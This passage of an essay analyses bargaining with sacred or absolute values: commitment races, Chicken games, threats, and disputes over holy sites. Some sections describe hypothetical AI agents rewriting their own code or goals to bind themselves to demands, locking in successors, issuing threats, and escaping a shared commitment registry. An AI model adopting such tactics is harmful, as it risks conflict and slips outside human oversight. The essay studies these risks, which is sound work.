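Measured by its original values, A's payoff has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2 because it came to care more about the site. With those values, it could have had both the site and 40% of everything else.

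This happens because A now has more to lose if the talks fail. Suppose B has offered A the site, and A asks for half of the other goods as well. If A values the site at 0.2, it would get 0.2 by settling and 0.7 by winning, so it will hold out as long as the risk of failure is below 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. B would get 0.5 by conceding and 1 by winning, so B will hold out only up to a 50% risk, and A can outlast it. If A values the site at 1, A's limit drops to 0.5/1.5, or about 33%, and B can outlast A. If A ranks the site lexically above the other goods, it won't accept any risk of losing the site to get more of them. Zeuthen (1930) argued that the side less willing to risk failure gives way, and *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) lists his work among the justifications for Nash's solution.

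Other bargaining solutions weaken the result but do not reverse it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. When A values the site at 1, this solution gives A the site and 25% of the other goods, worth 0.45 by A's original values.

The loss also depends on what happens without a deal. If A already held the site and would keep it anyway, it would not matter how much A valued it. The two would split the other goods evenly, and A would end up with 0.7.

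If an arbitrator simply added up the parties' values, A would gain by caring more, and multiplying its values by ten would win it everything. Some philosophers recommend a similar sum for a person unsure which moral theory is true. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates this with someone who is one-third confident in Kant's ethics and two-thirds confident in utilitarianism, and who could avoid some trivial awkwardness by lying. The lie is so much worse under Kant's theory that this theory decides the matter, although the person thinks it is probably false. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose that such a person imagine representatives of each theory bargaining. They argue that this removes the problem of fanaticism, since nobody has to compare how much is at stake under each theory. Greaves and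 Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of adding up, but they don't consider the matter settled.

### Why lexical values don't fit the formula

The Nash solution needs each party to have an ordinary utility function, which a party with lexical priorities lacks. Suppose A ranks the site lexically above the other goods, so it prefers both to the site alone, and the site alone to the other goods alone. If A had an ordinary utility function, some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes would be as good for A as the middle one. But any gamble in which A might lose the site is worse for A than having the site for certain, however small the risk.

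Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every moral theory in their model treats risk in the ordinary way. They call this a little awkward because it excludes some theories that people might take seriously, and they say they don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to do without it. Still, once v reaches 1, A gets the site and nothing else however large v grows, so a lexical A would presumably get the same.

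### Where absolutism helps

A does better by making a threshold sacred, as with its demand for 70 units. If A refuses any deal worth less than 0.9 to it, such as the site and 70% of the other goods, and B gives in, A gets 0.9 instead of 0.6.

However, A's advantage depends on what its value requires. Suppose A simply regards anything below 0.9 as worthless. B could then propose a lottery that gives A a two-thirds chance of getting its 0.9 and otherwise gives B everything. A would accept this rather than no deal. This lottery is also the Nash solution when lotteries are allowed. It gives each party an average of 0.6, so the threshold gains A nothing. To keep its advantage, A has to refuse any deal that might leave it below 0.9, including a lottery.

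A also gains if it will accept any risk of conflict to get its whole claim. In Zeuthen's comparison, B gives way because there is a limit to the risk it will accept, while A has no limit. The lexical A would also accept any risk to get the site, but it would not press for other goods because doing so put the site at risk. To gain this advantage, A must be as unwilling to give up the last of the goods it claims as it is to give up the site.

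An agent could gain leverage without holding anything sacred if additional units of what it wants lost their value to it more slowly. The Nash solution ignores the scale of a party's values but responds to this rate of decline. Suppose B values its share of a prize linearly, while A's value is the square root of its share, so each additional bit matters less to A. If B gets x, the product of their values is x√(1 − x), which is largest when B gets two-thirds. If A's values became linear, A would get half instead of one-third. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses this case to show that the Nash solution gives less to parties that dislike risk.

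### Where absolutism hurts

Anyone who controls something an agent holds sacred can charge that agent everything else it has. Suppose B owns a relic that is worth 2 units to B and 10 to A, and A has 100 units to spend. The Nash solution puts the price halfway between, at 6. If A came to value the relic at 198 units or more, the price would be 100, all that A has. By its original values, A would be paying 100 units for something worth 10. Extortionists can exploit the same weakness without owning the sacred thing, as in the valley and dam case.

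Fanatics are vulnerable even when nobody controls what they want. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a mugger promises an enormous benefit for the victim's wallet. If the victim cares only about expected value and thinks there is a tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth, a large enough promise makes it seem right to hand over the wallet. Baker notes that a low enough upper limit on how good any outcome can be protects against this. If the mugger offers a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit worth 10 million units, an unbounded agent would hand over up to 10 units, while an agent for whom nothing is worth more than 1,000 units would hand over at most 0.001.

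But Baker also thinks it seems rational to value some goods without limit, such as happy days of life. He doesn't think lexical rankings avoid the problem either, since the tiniest chance of the higher good still outweighs any amount of the lower one.

Such offers can look like fair trades. Suppose A adopts a value that makes getting all 100 units worth 10,000, while smaller shares are still worth one per unit. B offers to replace their even split with a lottery in which A has a 2% chance of everything and B gets everything otherwise. A accepts because it values the lottery at 200 and the even split at 50. B now expects 98 units instead of 50. Both have gained by their present values, but if A adopted its value to win more units, it has cut its expected share from 50 to 2.

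### Two absolute claims on one shrine

Suppose A and B both hold sacred a shrine that they cannot physically divide. Ord suggests several solutions to a similar problem, in which two people can each spend a Sunday afternoon on their own moral project or achieve much more by working together on one of them. Each thinks the other's project is less valuable and would rather work alone than join it. If the situation recurs every week, they can alternate between the projects. If it happens only once, they can toss a coin, perhaps a weighted one. Or they can choose one project, and its supporter can redirect some of their charitable giving to a cause the other prefers.

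Even an absolutist can prefer a coin toss to a fight. Suppose that if A and B fight over a shrine, each has a 40% chance of winning it and there is a 20% chance that the fighting destroys it. If each wants only the best chance of holding the shrine, both prefer a coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance. But if A's value forbids it to consent to any procedure that might give B the shrine, A will fight despite the lower odds.

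The loser of the toss must also keep to the result. Losing cuts its chance of getting the shrine from 50% to zero, while fighting would give it a 40% chance. Ord suggests that parties who don't trust each other could put money in escrow, to be forfeited by whoever breaks the deal. But losing money won't deter someone who would give up everything for the shrine. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help if the contract physically controlled the shrine. Ord also points out that people with an absolute rule against lying or breaking promises are easier to trade with.

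Time-sharing works if A's and B's sacred values require only access to the shrine. But if A's value forbids B's rites there, every week that B has the shrine violates that value.

Ord finds that a side payment usually beats a coin toss when people value the payments roughly in proportion to their size. But if A is a strict absolutist, A won't accept any amount of ordinary goods for the shrine. B might do better to offer something else that A holds sacred, such as a second shrine. Ord also mentions a currency that people could exchange only for moral services, which might ease their discomfort about trading sacred things for ordinary ones.

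### Threats

Moral trade gives each side a reason to learn what the other cares about, and that knowledge is also useful for threats. In an example from Forethought's essay, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Ord describes a milder problem: someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if their offers did more harm than good.

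Moorhouse and MacAskill are more worried. They argue that spending a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future, if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. In one calculation from MacAskill's series, executed threats use 1% of all resources. If good and bad weigh equally, the loss is only 2 percentage points, because that 1% does harm instead of good. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good that the other 99% could do. Threats to cause harm also tend to give more leverage than threats to withhold something good, because harm often takes fewer resources to produce than a benefit of the same size.

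Satiable values do well in ordinary trade but may be especially vulnerable to small amounts of bad. On some of these views, the value of good things soon reaches a limit, while bad things count separately. Using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends could then rule out a mostly great future. Someone with such values might need only one galaxy for the good things they want, but would still care about what happens in all the others.

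Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires sacrifices, but say they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". Researchers have published little on it, partly because they fear that discussing threats could encourage them. One proposed defence is surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about.

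A ban on threats would have to define them, and parties with different values may not agree on a legal system that reliably prevents them. Existing law against blackmail and extortion doesn't cover every harmful demand. For example, Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. Sacred claims are also hard to classify. If A says it will fight for a valley, it may be threatening B or truthfully describing its values, and if A adopted those values to bargain, it is doing both.

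## What happens when several parties commit to incompatible demands?

So far we have mostly treated B as passive while A decides whether to bind itself. If B can bind itself too, their bargain becomes a game of Chicken, in which each party wants the other to back down and both do worst if neither does.

### The 100 units as a game of Chicken

Suppose A and B must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between binding themselves to demand 70 units and staying flexible.

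| | B stays flexible | B commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50 each | A gets 30, B gets 70 |
| A commits to 70 | A gets 70, B gets 30 | 10 each |

Let p be the chance that B commits. A averages 70 − 60p if it commits and 50 − 20p if it stays flexible, so committing is better when p is below 0.5.

Earlier, when B could not commit, A gained from committing only if B gave in more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold is lower now because staying flexible no longer guarantees A 50 units. A gets only 30 if it stays flexible and B commits.

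The game has two equilibria in which one party commits and the other gives way, but the payoffs don't determine which party does which. In a third equilibrium, each commits with probability 0.5, which makes the other equally well off whether or not it commits. Both then commit a quarter of the time, and each averages 70 − 60 × 0.5 = 40 units. This equilibrium also describes a large population of agents that meet at random. While fewer than half have committed, an agent does better by committing, so more do. Once half have committed, there is no further gain from committing, and agents average 40 units, compared with the 50 they would each get if nobody could commit.

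What if the demand is some other number, d, between 50 and 90? Against a flexible B, committing gains A d − 50 units. Against a committed B it loses A 90 − d units, because A gets 10 instead of the 100 − d that B left for it. The two balance when (1 − p)(d − 50) = p(90 − d), which gives

p = (d − 50) / 40

If d is 85, A gets 35 units more by committing than by staying flexible when B is flexible, and 5 units less when B commits. Committing is therefore better for A unless B's chance of committing is above 35/40 = 0.875. In the mixed equilibrium, each party commits with probability 0.875, so both commit about 77% of the time. Each averages the same as a flexible party would, which is 50 − 0.875 × 35, or about 19 units.

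| Demand open to each party | Committing pays if the other's chance is below | Chance of conflict | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 6% | 47.5 |
| 70 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| 85 | 87.5% | 77% | 19 |

A greedier demand leads to more conflict because it leaves the other party with less to lose by fighting. A party that is offered 15 units and can get 10 from a fight would lose only 5 by fighting, so it has little reason to be careful about risking one.

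The parties could avoid incompatible commitments by watching the same coin toss and letting it decide who may commit. Each would average 50 units, and the loser would still prefer its 30 units to a fight. But they would have to agree to use the coin toss before either one commits.

### When an attempt to commit can fail

Schelling warned that two parties might bind themselves to incompatible positions, but he gave no formal model. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) provided the first. In it, two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. The loss may be nothing, or it may exceed the value of any deal. Crawford found that if losses that large are unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

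Weak commitments make conflict harder to avoid. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, also gets this result in a close variant, where the risk of conflict is unavoidable if each party's chance q of facing a prohibitive cost of backing down is below one half. Suppose q is 0.1 and both parties plan to demand exactly half. If A asks for slightly more, there is a 9% chance that A will be stuck with its demand while B is free to concede, and only a 1% chance that both will be stuck. A small increase is therefore worth the risk, and B can reason in the same way. If q is high, asking for more leads to conflict too often, and compatible demands can hold.

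Dutta constructs an equilibrium in which each party demands a share (1 + q)/2 of the amount in dispute. If q is 0.2, each demands 60% of the 80 disputed units, or 58 of the total 100 once we add the 10 each is sure of. They fight 4% of the time and average about 48 units each, so the damage is small.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) reach a much bleaker conclusion in *Disagreement and Authority*, which considers irrevocable commitments that slightly lower the payoff of whoever makes them. Either one side takes the whole surplus or, in the only symmetric equilibrium, the two sides will probably fail to agree. In a 2008 article, they added the possibility that an attempt to commit fails. If attempts succeed with probability q < 1, both parties try to claim everything and conflict occurs with probability q².

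This result rests on several assumptions, which *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022), a survey of this research, states explicitly. The parties attempt to commit simultaneously and at a small cost. Their chance of success does not depend on how much they demand. Commitments last forever, so the whole prize is lost if both attempts succeed. If only one succeeds, the other party accepts whatever that demand leaves it. If both fail, the parties divide the prize as they would have without trying to commit.

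In the 100-unit bargain, claiming everything means demanding 90 and leaving the other party the 10 it could get from a fight. Suppose an attempt to commit to this demand succeeds with probability q = 0.8, and B tries it. If A stays flexible, it gets 10 when B succeeds and 50 when B fails, so it averages 18. If A tries too, it averages 24.4, because it gets 90 when it succeeds and B fails. So A also tries, and they fight 64% of the time. If q were 0.99, they would fight 98% of the time and average less than 11 units each.

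The parties don't both commit to 50 because, if B has committed to 50, A can get the same 50 by staying flexible and avoid the downside of committing. But if A stays flexible, B has no reason to stop at 50.

Dutta objects to the assumption that the chance of success is fixed. A party sticks to its demand when backing down would be worse, which depends on how much the other side's demand leaves for it. If A demands 90, B gains almost nothing by conceding, so A's large demand strengthens B's commitment. Dutta considers parties whose costs of backing down can take any value within a range, and who learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Conflict then disappears if both face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

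Dutta illustrates this with the campaigner Anna Hazare, who clashed with the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose far more by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down.

The better model for AI agents depends on how they commit. An agent that stakes its reputation on getting 70 units can still weigh the damage to its reputation against the offer, as in Dutta's model. An agent that tries to rewrite itself to hold 70 units sacred will either succeed or fail. If it succeeds, the size of B's offer no longer matters. This is closer to what Ellingsen and Miettinen assume.

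### What the other side sees first

Conflict in the Ellingsen and Miettinen model also depends on the parties not seeing each other's attempts. Miettinen describes work by Li and by Chung and Wood in which the second party sees the first party's attempt and the size of its demand before making its own decision. The first party then asks for less, so that the second has something to lose.

Suppose again that attempts succeed 80% of the time. If B sees A trying to bind itself to a demand for 80 units, B averages 26 whether it stays flexible or tries to claim 90 itself, so even a tiny penalty for trying is enough to keep it flexible. This avoids conflict, and A averages 74. B also does better than the 24.4 it would average if both acted blindly. However, if B sees A's demand with any error, however slight, the original result can return. An AI that can prove roughly what it has committed to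 may therefore be no safer to deal with than one that can prove nothing.

Conflict also does less damage if commitments wear off. In a later model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, commitments decay at random and the parties can keep negotiating. They lose time instead of the whole prize, and they end up dividing it more evenly. Miettinen points to a finding by Kiefer that American labour disputes ended at a roughly constant rate however long they had lasted, which is what random decay would produce. Another study, however, found that British health insurance claims settled at an increasing rate. But an agent that adopts a sacred value may have made sure that its commitment will not decay.

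When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether they reach an efficient outcome. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Vanberg, studies parties who declare before each round that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. If a deal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if there are few enough parties and their declarations are likely enough to bind. If a deal needs only a majority, every equilibrium is efficient, because the others can leave out whoever has made the most aggressive commitment.

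A faction that holds 70 units of the prize sacred gains nothing if the other factions can form a majority and divide the prize without it. But majority rule requires an institution that can impose a deal on the losers. If the excluded faction can still start a war that ruins everyone, the others need its consent.

### Why learning can cost bargaining power

In these models, the rules let the parties choose when to commit. Kokotajlo asks what happens when agents can choose how soon to bind themselves and how much to learn first. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation.

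A bargainer does best to give way to an opponent it knows is already committed, so a party that learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond gets the smaller share. Kokotajlo therefore says that moving first has little to do with clock time. If B commits on Monday and A, unaware of this, makes an incompatible commitment on Tuesday, B gains nothing from committing earlier, and the two fight.

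Learning is still useful in other ways, since A might find out that the prize is worth less than it thought, that B is better armed, or that its own idea of a fair division is mistaken. Both parties would be better off if both learned these things before committing. But each does better by committing a little earlier than the other, so both may commit knowing much less than they would like. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players could let a pot of money grow but each is tempted to take it just before the other does.

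In his main example, neither side intends to exploit anyone. Two AIs think about commitment races, and each changes itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. One thinks demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The historic site from the previous section shows how small the disagreement could be. When A values the site as much as all the other goods together, the Nash solution gives A only the site, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives A a quarter of the other goods. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A sees an offer of only the site as bullying, and B sees a request for anything more the same way. They would go to war over a quarter of the other goods, even though each kept to its own standard.

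Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, whereas a person can hardly bind themselves to lifelong revenge at will. Others might find the AI's commitment easier to believe. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people, and may worry less about their reputation if a single threat could win them so much that later dealings hardly matter, or if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents. He adds that people do fight such conflicts, especially where no authority can restrain them.

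Kokotajlo once had a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, toddlers can't make themselves carry out such threats. Some years ago Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

He describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. His argument also depends on agents that respond to whatever situation they find, regardless of how it came about. An agent that refuses to reward opponents for making themselves immovable is less of a coward, although we have seen that this policy has its own difficulties.

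### Two successors that each demand 60%

The race to commit is worse when agents can commit faster than they can check on each other, as with DiGiovanni's two AIs, which can each lock a successor into demanding 60%. If they are dividing our 100 units and each needs a week to verify what the other has done, they could both commit to demanding 60 before either finds out about the other's commitment.

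Each AI becomes able to build such a successor at a random moment in the same year, and builds it at once unless it has already seen the other's. An AI that is more than a week ahead gets 60 units, and the slower one sees the successor and accepts 40. If they are less than a week apart, both build successors and each gets 10. This happens about 4% of the time, so each AI averages about 48 units. An AI that held back while the other went ahead would get 40, so each does better by racing.

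Suppose instead that both AIs gain the ability at some random moment in the same month. If both race, the chance of a collision rises to about 41%, and racing earns them only about 34 units on average. Each would do better to do the opposite of what it expects the other to do, so they are playing Chicken again. As before, an AI that expects the other to race does better by racing too only if the chance of a collision is below 25%.

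The risk depends on how long verification takes compared with how far apart the AIs are likely to be. If they could verify within a day, the risk in the second case would fall from 41% to about 7%. A rule that slowed down the building of successors would have a similar effect.

A locked-in successor also makes the conflict harder to resolve because, unlike people, it can't look for an excuse to back down. After a week, both AIs know that their demands add up to 120, and each would rather take 40 than fight. But if they have handed control of their resources to their successors, the AIs can no longer concede, and the successors don't want to.

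### Keeping demands near a fair split

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents needn't hurry to commit, because they can refuse to look at each other until they have done so. They only have to commit before their reasoning becomes too complex for the others to simulate. On this account, an agent does best to demand about half, because that will probably be compatible with the demands others choose without looking.

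If two agents each demand 49% of a pie, their demands are compatible, and the essay suggests that backup commitments could divide the remaining 2%.

This reply depends on the agents having nearly the same idea of what is fair, and in a simple case people do. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a split, and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer kept 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, both could first bind themselves, simultaneously and irrevocably, to a minimum share. Both mostly committed to about half, although the standard theory predicts that the responder will demand 10 euros and the proposer will stay flexible. In later rounds almost no money was lost. Without commitments, proposers took the larger share and responders often rejected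 small offers.

The result is encouraging, but 12 euros has an obvious midpoint, and the participants had several rounds to learn what others would ask for. Two AIs may get only one chance to agree, and what they are dividing may have no midpoint that both recognise. Each side may also pick the standard of fairness that suits it. In other experiments that Miettinen reviews, people often made self-serving demands and took longer to agree when more than one division could be called fair.

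### Punishing in proportion

The same essay proposes that agents punish each other in proportion to the size of the overlap. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything above 49% that the other takes, then destroys a further 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment increases the other agent's shortfall and so triggers more punishment, but the punishments shrink at every step. Both agents end up with 47%, so an overlap of 2% of the pie leads them to destroy 6% of it.

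The further punishment is meant to discourage greed. Suppose B demands 50 of the 100 units and only destroys what A takes above 50. A can then demand 70 at no risk, because it gets 70 if B gives in and still keeps 50 if not. If both also apply the further punishment, A ends up with 30 units and B with 10. This gives A a reason not to demand 70, but it also leaves B much worse off.

Proportionate punishment works only if the demands overlap slightly. If both successors demand 60 under these rules, each ends up with 20 units, which is better than the 10 from a fight. If both demanded more than about 63, they would do no better than by fighting. The agents must also be able to inflict small, measurable losses that don't escalate, which is easier with financial penalties than with military force.

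Sacred values fit this scheme badly. If A adopts a value under which any loss of the valley is intolerable, A has no reason to respond mildly to a small loss. To follow the scheme, A would need a sacred value that allows proportionate responses, such as an absolute rule to punish in exactly this way.

After identifying a flaw in the argument for refusing to look, the essay makes a more modest claim for the whole scheme. It argues that if both sides race to commit and their commitments overlap only a little, proportionate punishment keeps the overlap from becoming a disaster.

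### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal would require agents to register every commitment with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, which would record the time of each. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, during which its owner could withdraw it.

Suppose A registers a demand for 60 units at noon, and B registers the same demand a minute later without having seen A's. Each demand becomes binding after an hour. Because B registered later, it may make its final decision depend on A's, so it chooses to withdraw unless A does. A keeps its demand, which becomes binding, while B's lapses and B takes the remaining 40. During the hour, both can also look for a deal they would prefer to this one.

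Both parties file their final decisions in a sealed form that the authority can check later. Otherwise they would race to announce that they weren't going to withdraw. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages leaks.

The delay prevents a collision, but it doesn't make the result fair, since whoever registers first still gets 60. B could also ignore its chance to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness, and hope that A backs down. A could try to cheat by announcing that it will never withdraw and paying a trusted third party to file the sealed decision.

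The scheme also depends on everyone committing through the authority. It works best if outside commitments are difficult or penalized, and an agent that already has an advantage in committing on its own has little reason to join. If a system binds itself by privately rewriting its own goals, the authority has no registered commitment to delay.

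## Are human conflicts over sacred claims harder to settle?

People have long made sacred claims to land and shrines. Many scholars think the resulting conflicts are unusually hard to settle because nobody can divide a holy place or a homeland the way A and B might divide 100 units.

### Bargaining over something nobody can divide

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars. He imagines two states that dispute $100 and can either agree on a split or fight. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability p, and fighting costs A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize. Both then do better with any peaceful deal that gives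 A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B

Such deals exist as long as war costs something and neither side likes to gamble for its own sake.

If the prize is a shrine, the side without it gets $0 by accepting that and $30 by fighting, so the two sides fight. Fearon grants that this can happen when war costs little. If war cost each side $60, fighting would be worth −$10, and the side without the shrine would accept that instead.

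But Fearon thinks states can nearly always find something in between. One side can pay the other or give way on another issue, or they can take turns or draw lots. In the example, both sides prefer a lottery to war if it gives A anywhere between a 30% and a 70% chance of the shrine, so the lottery restores the whole bargaining range. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and as late as 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

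States often fail to settle disputes through payments, lotteries or taking turns, and Fearon usually blames domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian war, for example, began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have alternated, but that would have violated so many conventions that nobody could have made it work domestically. After the rise of nationalism, leaders also found it harder to trade territory than earlier rulers had. On this account, a sacred claim blocks a settlement only if the people behind it refuse all three methods.

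### Holy places and holy lands

The political scientist Ron Hassner argues on *holy places*, a web page that summarises his research, that sacred sites are indivisible, unlike other plots of land, because of how believers experience the sacred. He also calls holy sites "non-fungible". Dumper explains in *Managing Contested Holy Sites* that this means nobody can exchange them or compensate for their loss, as they could with a mineral deposit. Taking turns may also fail, because some religious people feel that their sacred ground loses its sacredness if the other side even sets foot on it (Breger, 2021).

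Hassner's main examples of failure are the Temple Mount in Jerusalem and Ayodhya in India. At the Temple Mount, which Muslims call Haram al-Sharif, failed talks led to the clashes of 2000. At Ayodhya, competing Hindu and Muslim claims ended with the destruction of a mosque in 1992. Hassner counts Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979 as more successful compromises, but he believes rival groups can share only small folk sites that hardly matter to either religion.

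Holy places also make it harder for leaders to back down. Hassner, writing about insurgents who fight from sacred sites, argues that such sites deepen audience costs by adding a religious dimension and widen them by drawing the attention of believers far away.

Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, accepts that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible, but thinks scholars are wrong to say the same of whole lands. A shrine has clear boundaries, while a sacred land is mostly an abstract idea that may bear little resemblance to the disputed territory. Believers can therefore keep the idea whole while their government gives up some of the ground. For example, successive Israeli governments from 1972 proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but the Palestine Liberation Organization took over its governance in 1993 and Israel dismantled its settlements there in 2005.

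The vagueness that helps here may not last. Hassner argues in *The Path to Intractability* that as a territorial dispute ages, people come to see the territory as more of a whole, its boundaries become clearer, and substitutes become harder to find. A bargainer who wants a firm commitment would welcome these changes because, as Schelling's argument about principles suggests, concessions that don't visibly break a claim are easier to find when the claim is vaguer.

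### Claims that trap the people who make them

Believers may not have started out seeing the land as indivisible. Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues that in Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir, whether territory appeared indivisible depended on how the parties justified their claims during negotiations. The parties chose their justifications to gain a bargaining advantage, but each justification appealed only to some audiences. Some justifications built ties between coalitions and let each side recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others locked the parties into their positions.

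For example, A could claim a river valley because its farmers need the water or because its ancestors are buried there. B's farmers need water too, so the two sides can discuss a claim based on water. The claim based on ancestors may rally more of A's people, but it also makes anyone on A's side who later proposes sharing the valley look like a traitor.

This is the closest thing in human politics to an adopted sacred value. The leaders pick the claim for its bargaining advantage and end up unable to retreat from it. Goddard describes this outcome as unintended, but some people seek it. Breger reports that two rabbis urged Jews to visit the Temple Mount so that negotiators would treat it as sacred and non-negotiable.

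Goddard's account might suggest that people can undo the indivisibility they have constructed. In a post reproduced in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she writes that indivisible territory is a social construct and far from inevitable. Sosis quotes a reply from Monica Duffy Toft, another political scientist. Toft sees no good reason to treat constructed indivisibility differently from the natural kind, like that of the baby in the story of King Solomon, unless someone can show that constructed realities are fairly easy to alter.

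Leaders can also cultivate a reputation for irrationality. The "madman theory", usually associated with Richard Nixon, holds that opponents will give way to a leader who seems capable of anything. This resembles Schelling's point about wanting to suspend one's own rationality, but it gives B less reason to concede. B knows that the other 30 units are safe if A holds exactly 70 sacred, but can't be sure of keeping them if A seems capable of anything. Inflexibility on a single known point should therefore be more useful in a bargain than general unpredictability.

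### What happens when someone offers to pay

Fearon's argument relies heavily on side payments. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people in a real conflict respond to them. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

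All the participants opposed compromise on these issues. Some opposed it no matter how great the benefit to their people. These participants, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. A third saw the basic deal, which required a painful compromise in exchange for peace. Another third saw the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side, chosen to add no material value. Each survey included two such experiments, and the table gives one from each. Every deal included a two-state solution.

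| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
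| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

The participants who weren't absolutists reacted as Fearon would expect, opposing the deal less when it came with an added benefit. The absolutists reacted to the added benefit with more anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. Some versions of the deal offered a life free of war or violence instead of money, and these also backfired.

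Adding money to a deal would therefore please about half of the settlers and students and enrage the other half. The angry half also becomes more willing to support violence, so the payment could make the deal harder to carry out even if it won more votes.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.52). For example, if 40% reacted that way to the basic deal, about 26% would do so after the concession. The odds that an absolutist refugee would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack fell by a similar factor. Among absolutist settlers, intense support for a violent response fell to a quarter of its earlier level, although the overall difference in settlers' support for violence was only borderline significant. Participants didn't seem to think the concessions made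 the deal more likely to succeed, so optimism about peace probably doesn't explain the change.

Absolutists may therefore compromise in exchange for something other than money, but each side may wait for the other to concede first. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before negotiating over the right of return, and a former Israeli general who said that Israel could deal once Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

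These deals were hypothetical, and people reported only how they felt and what they would support. A government actually offered $100 billion might find a way to accept it. The pattern isn't limited to ancient religious claims, though, and a claim can apparently become sacred within a few decades. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports the same backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no clear religious meaning at first.

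The refugees' answers are hard to reconcile with the classroom negotiations over the sacred forest, in which thinking about principles led to more impasses only among pairs with strong alternatives to a deal. Most of the refugees were absolutists, though they hardly had a strong alternative. One possible reason for the difference is that the students played assigned roles, while the refugees answered for themselves about their own families' homes. Another is that an angry survey answer doesn't commit anyone to rejecting a deal, whereas the students had to make a decision.

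### Do religious wars end in settlement less often?

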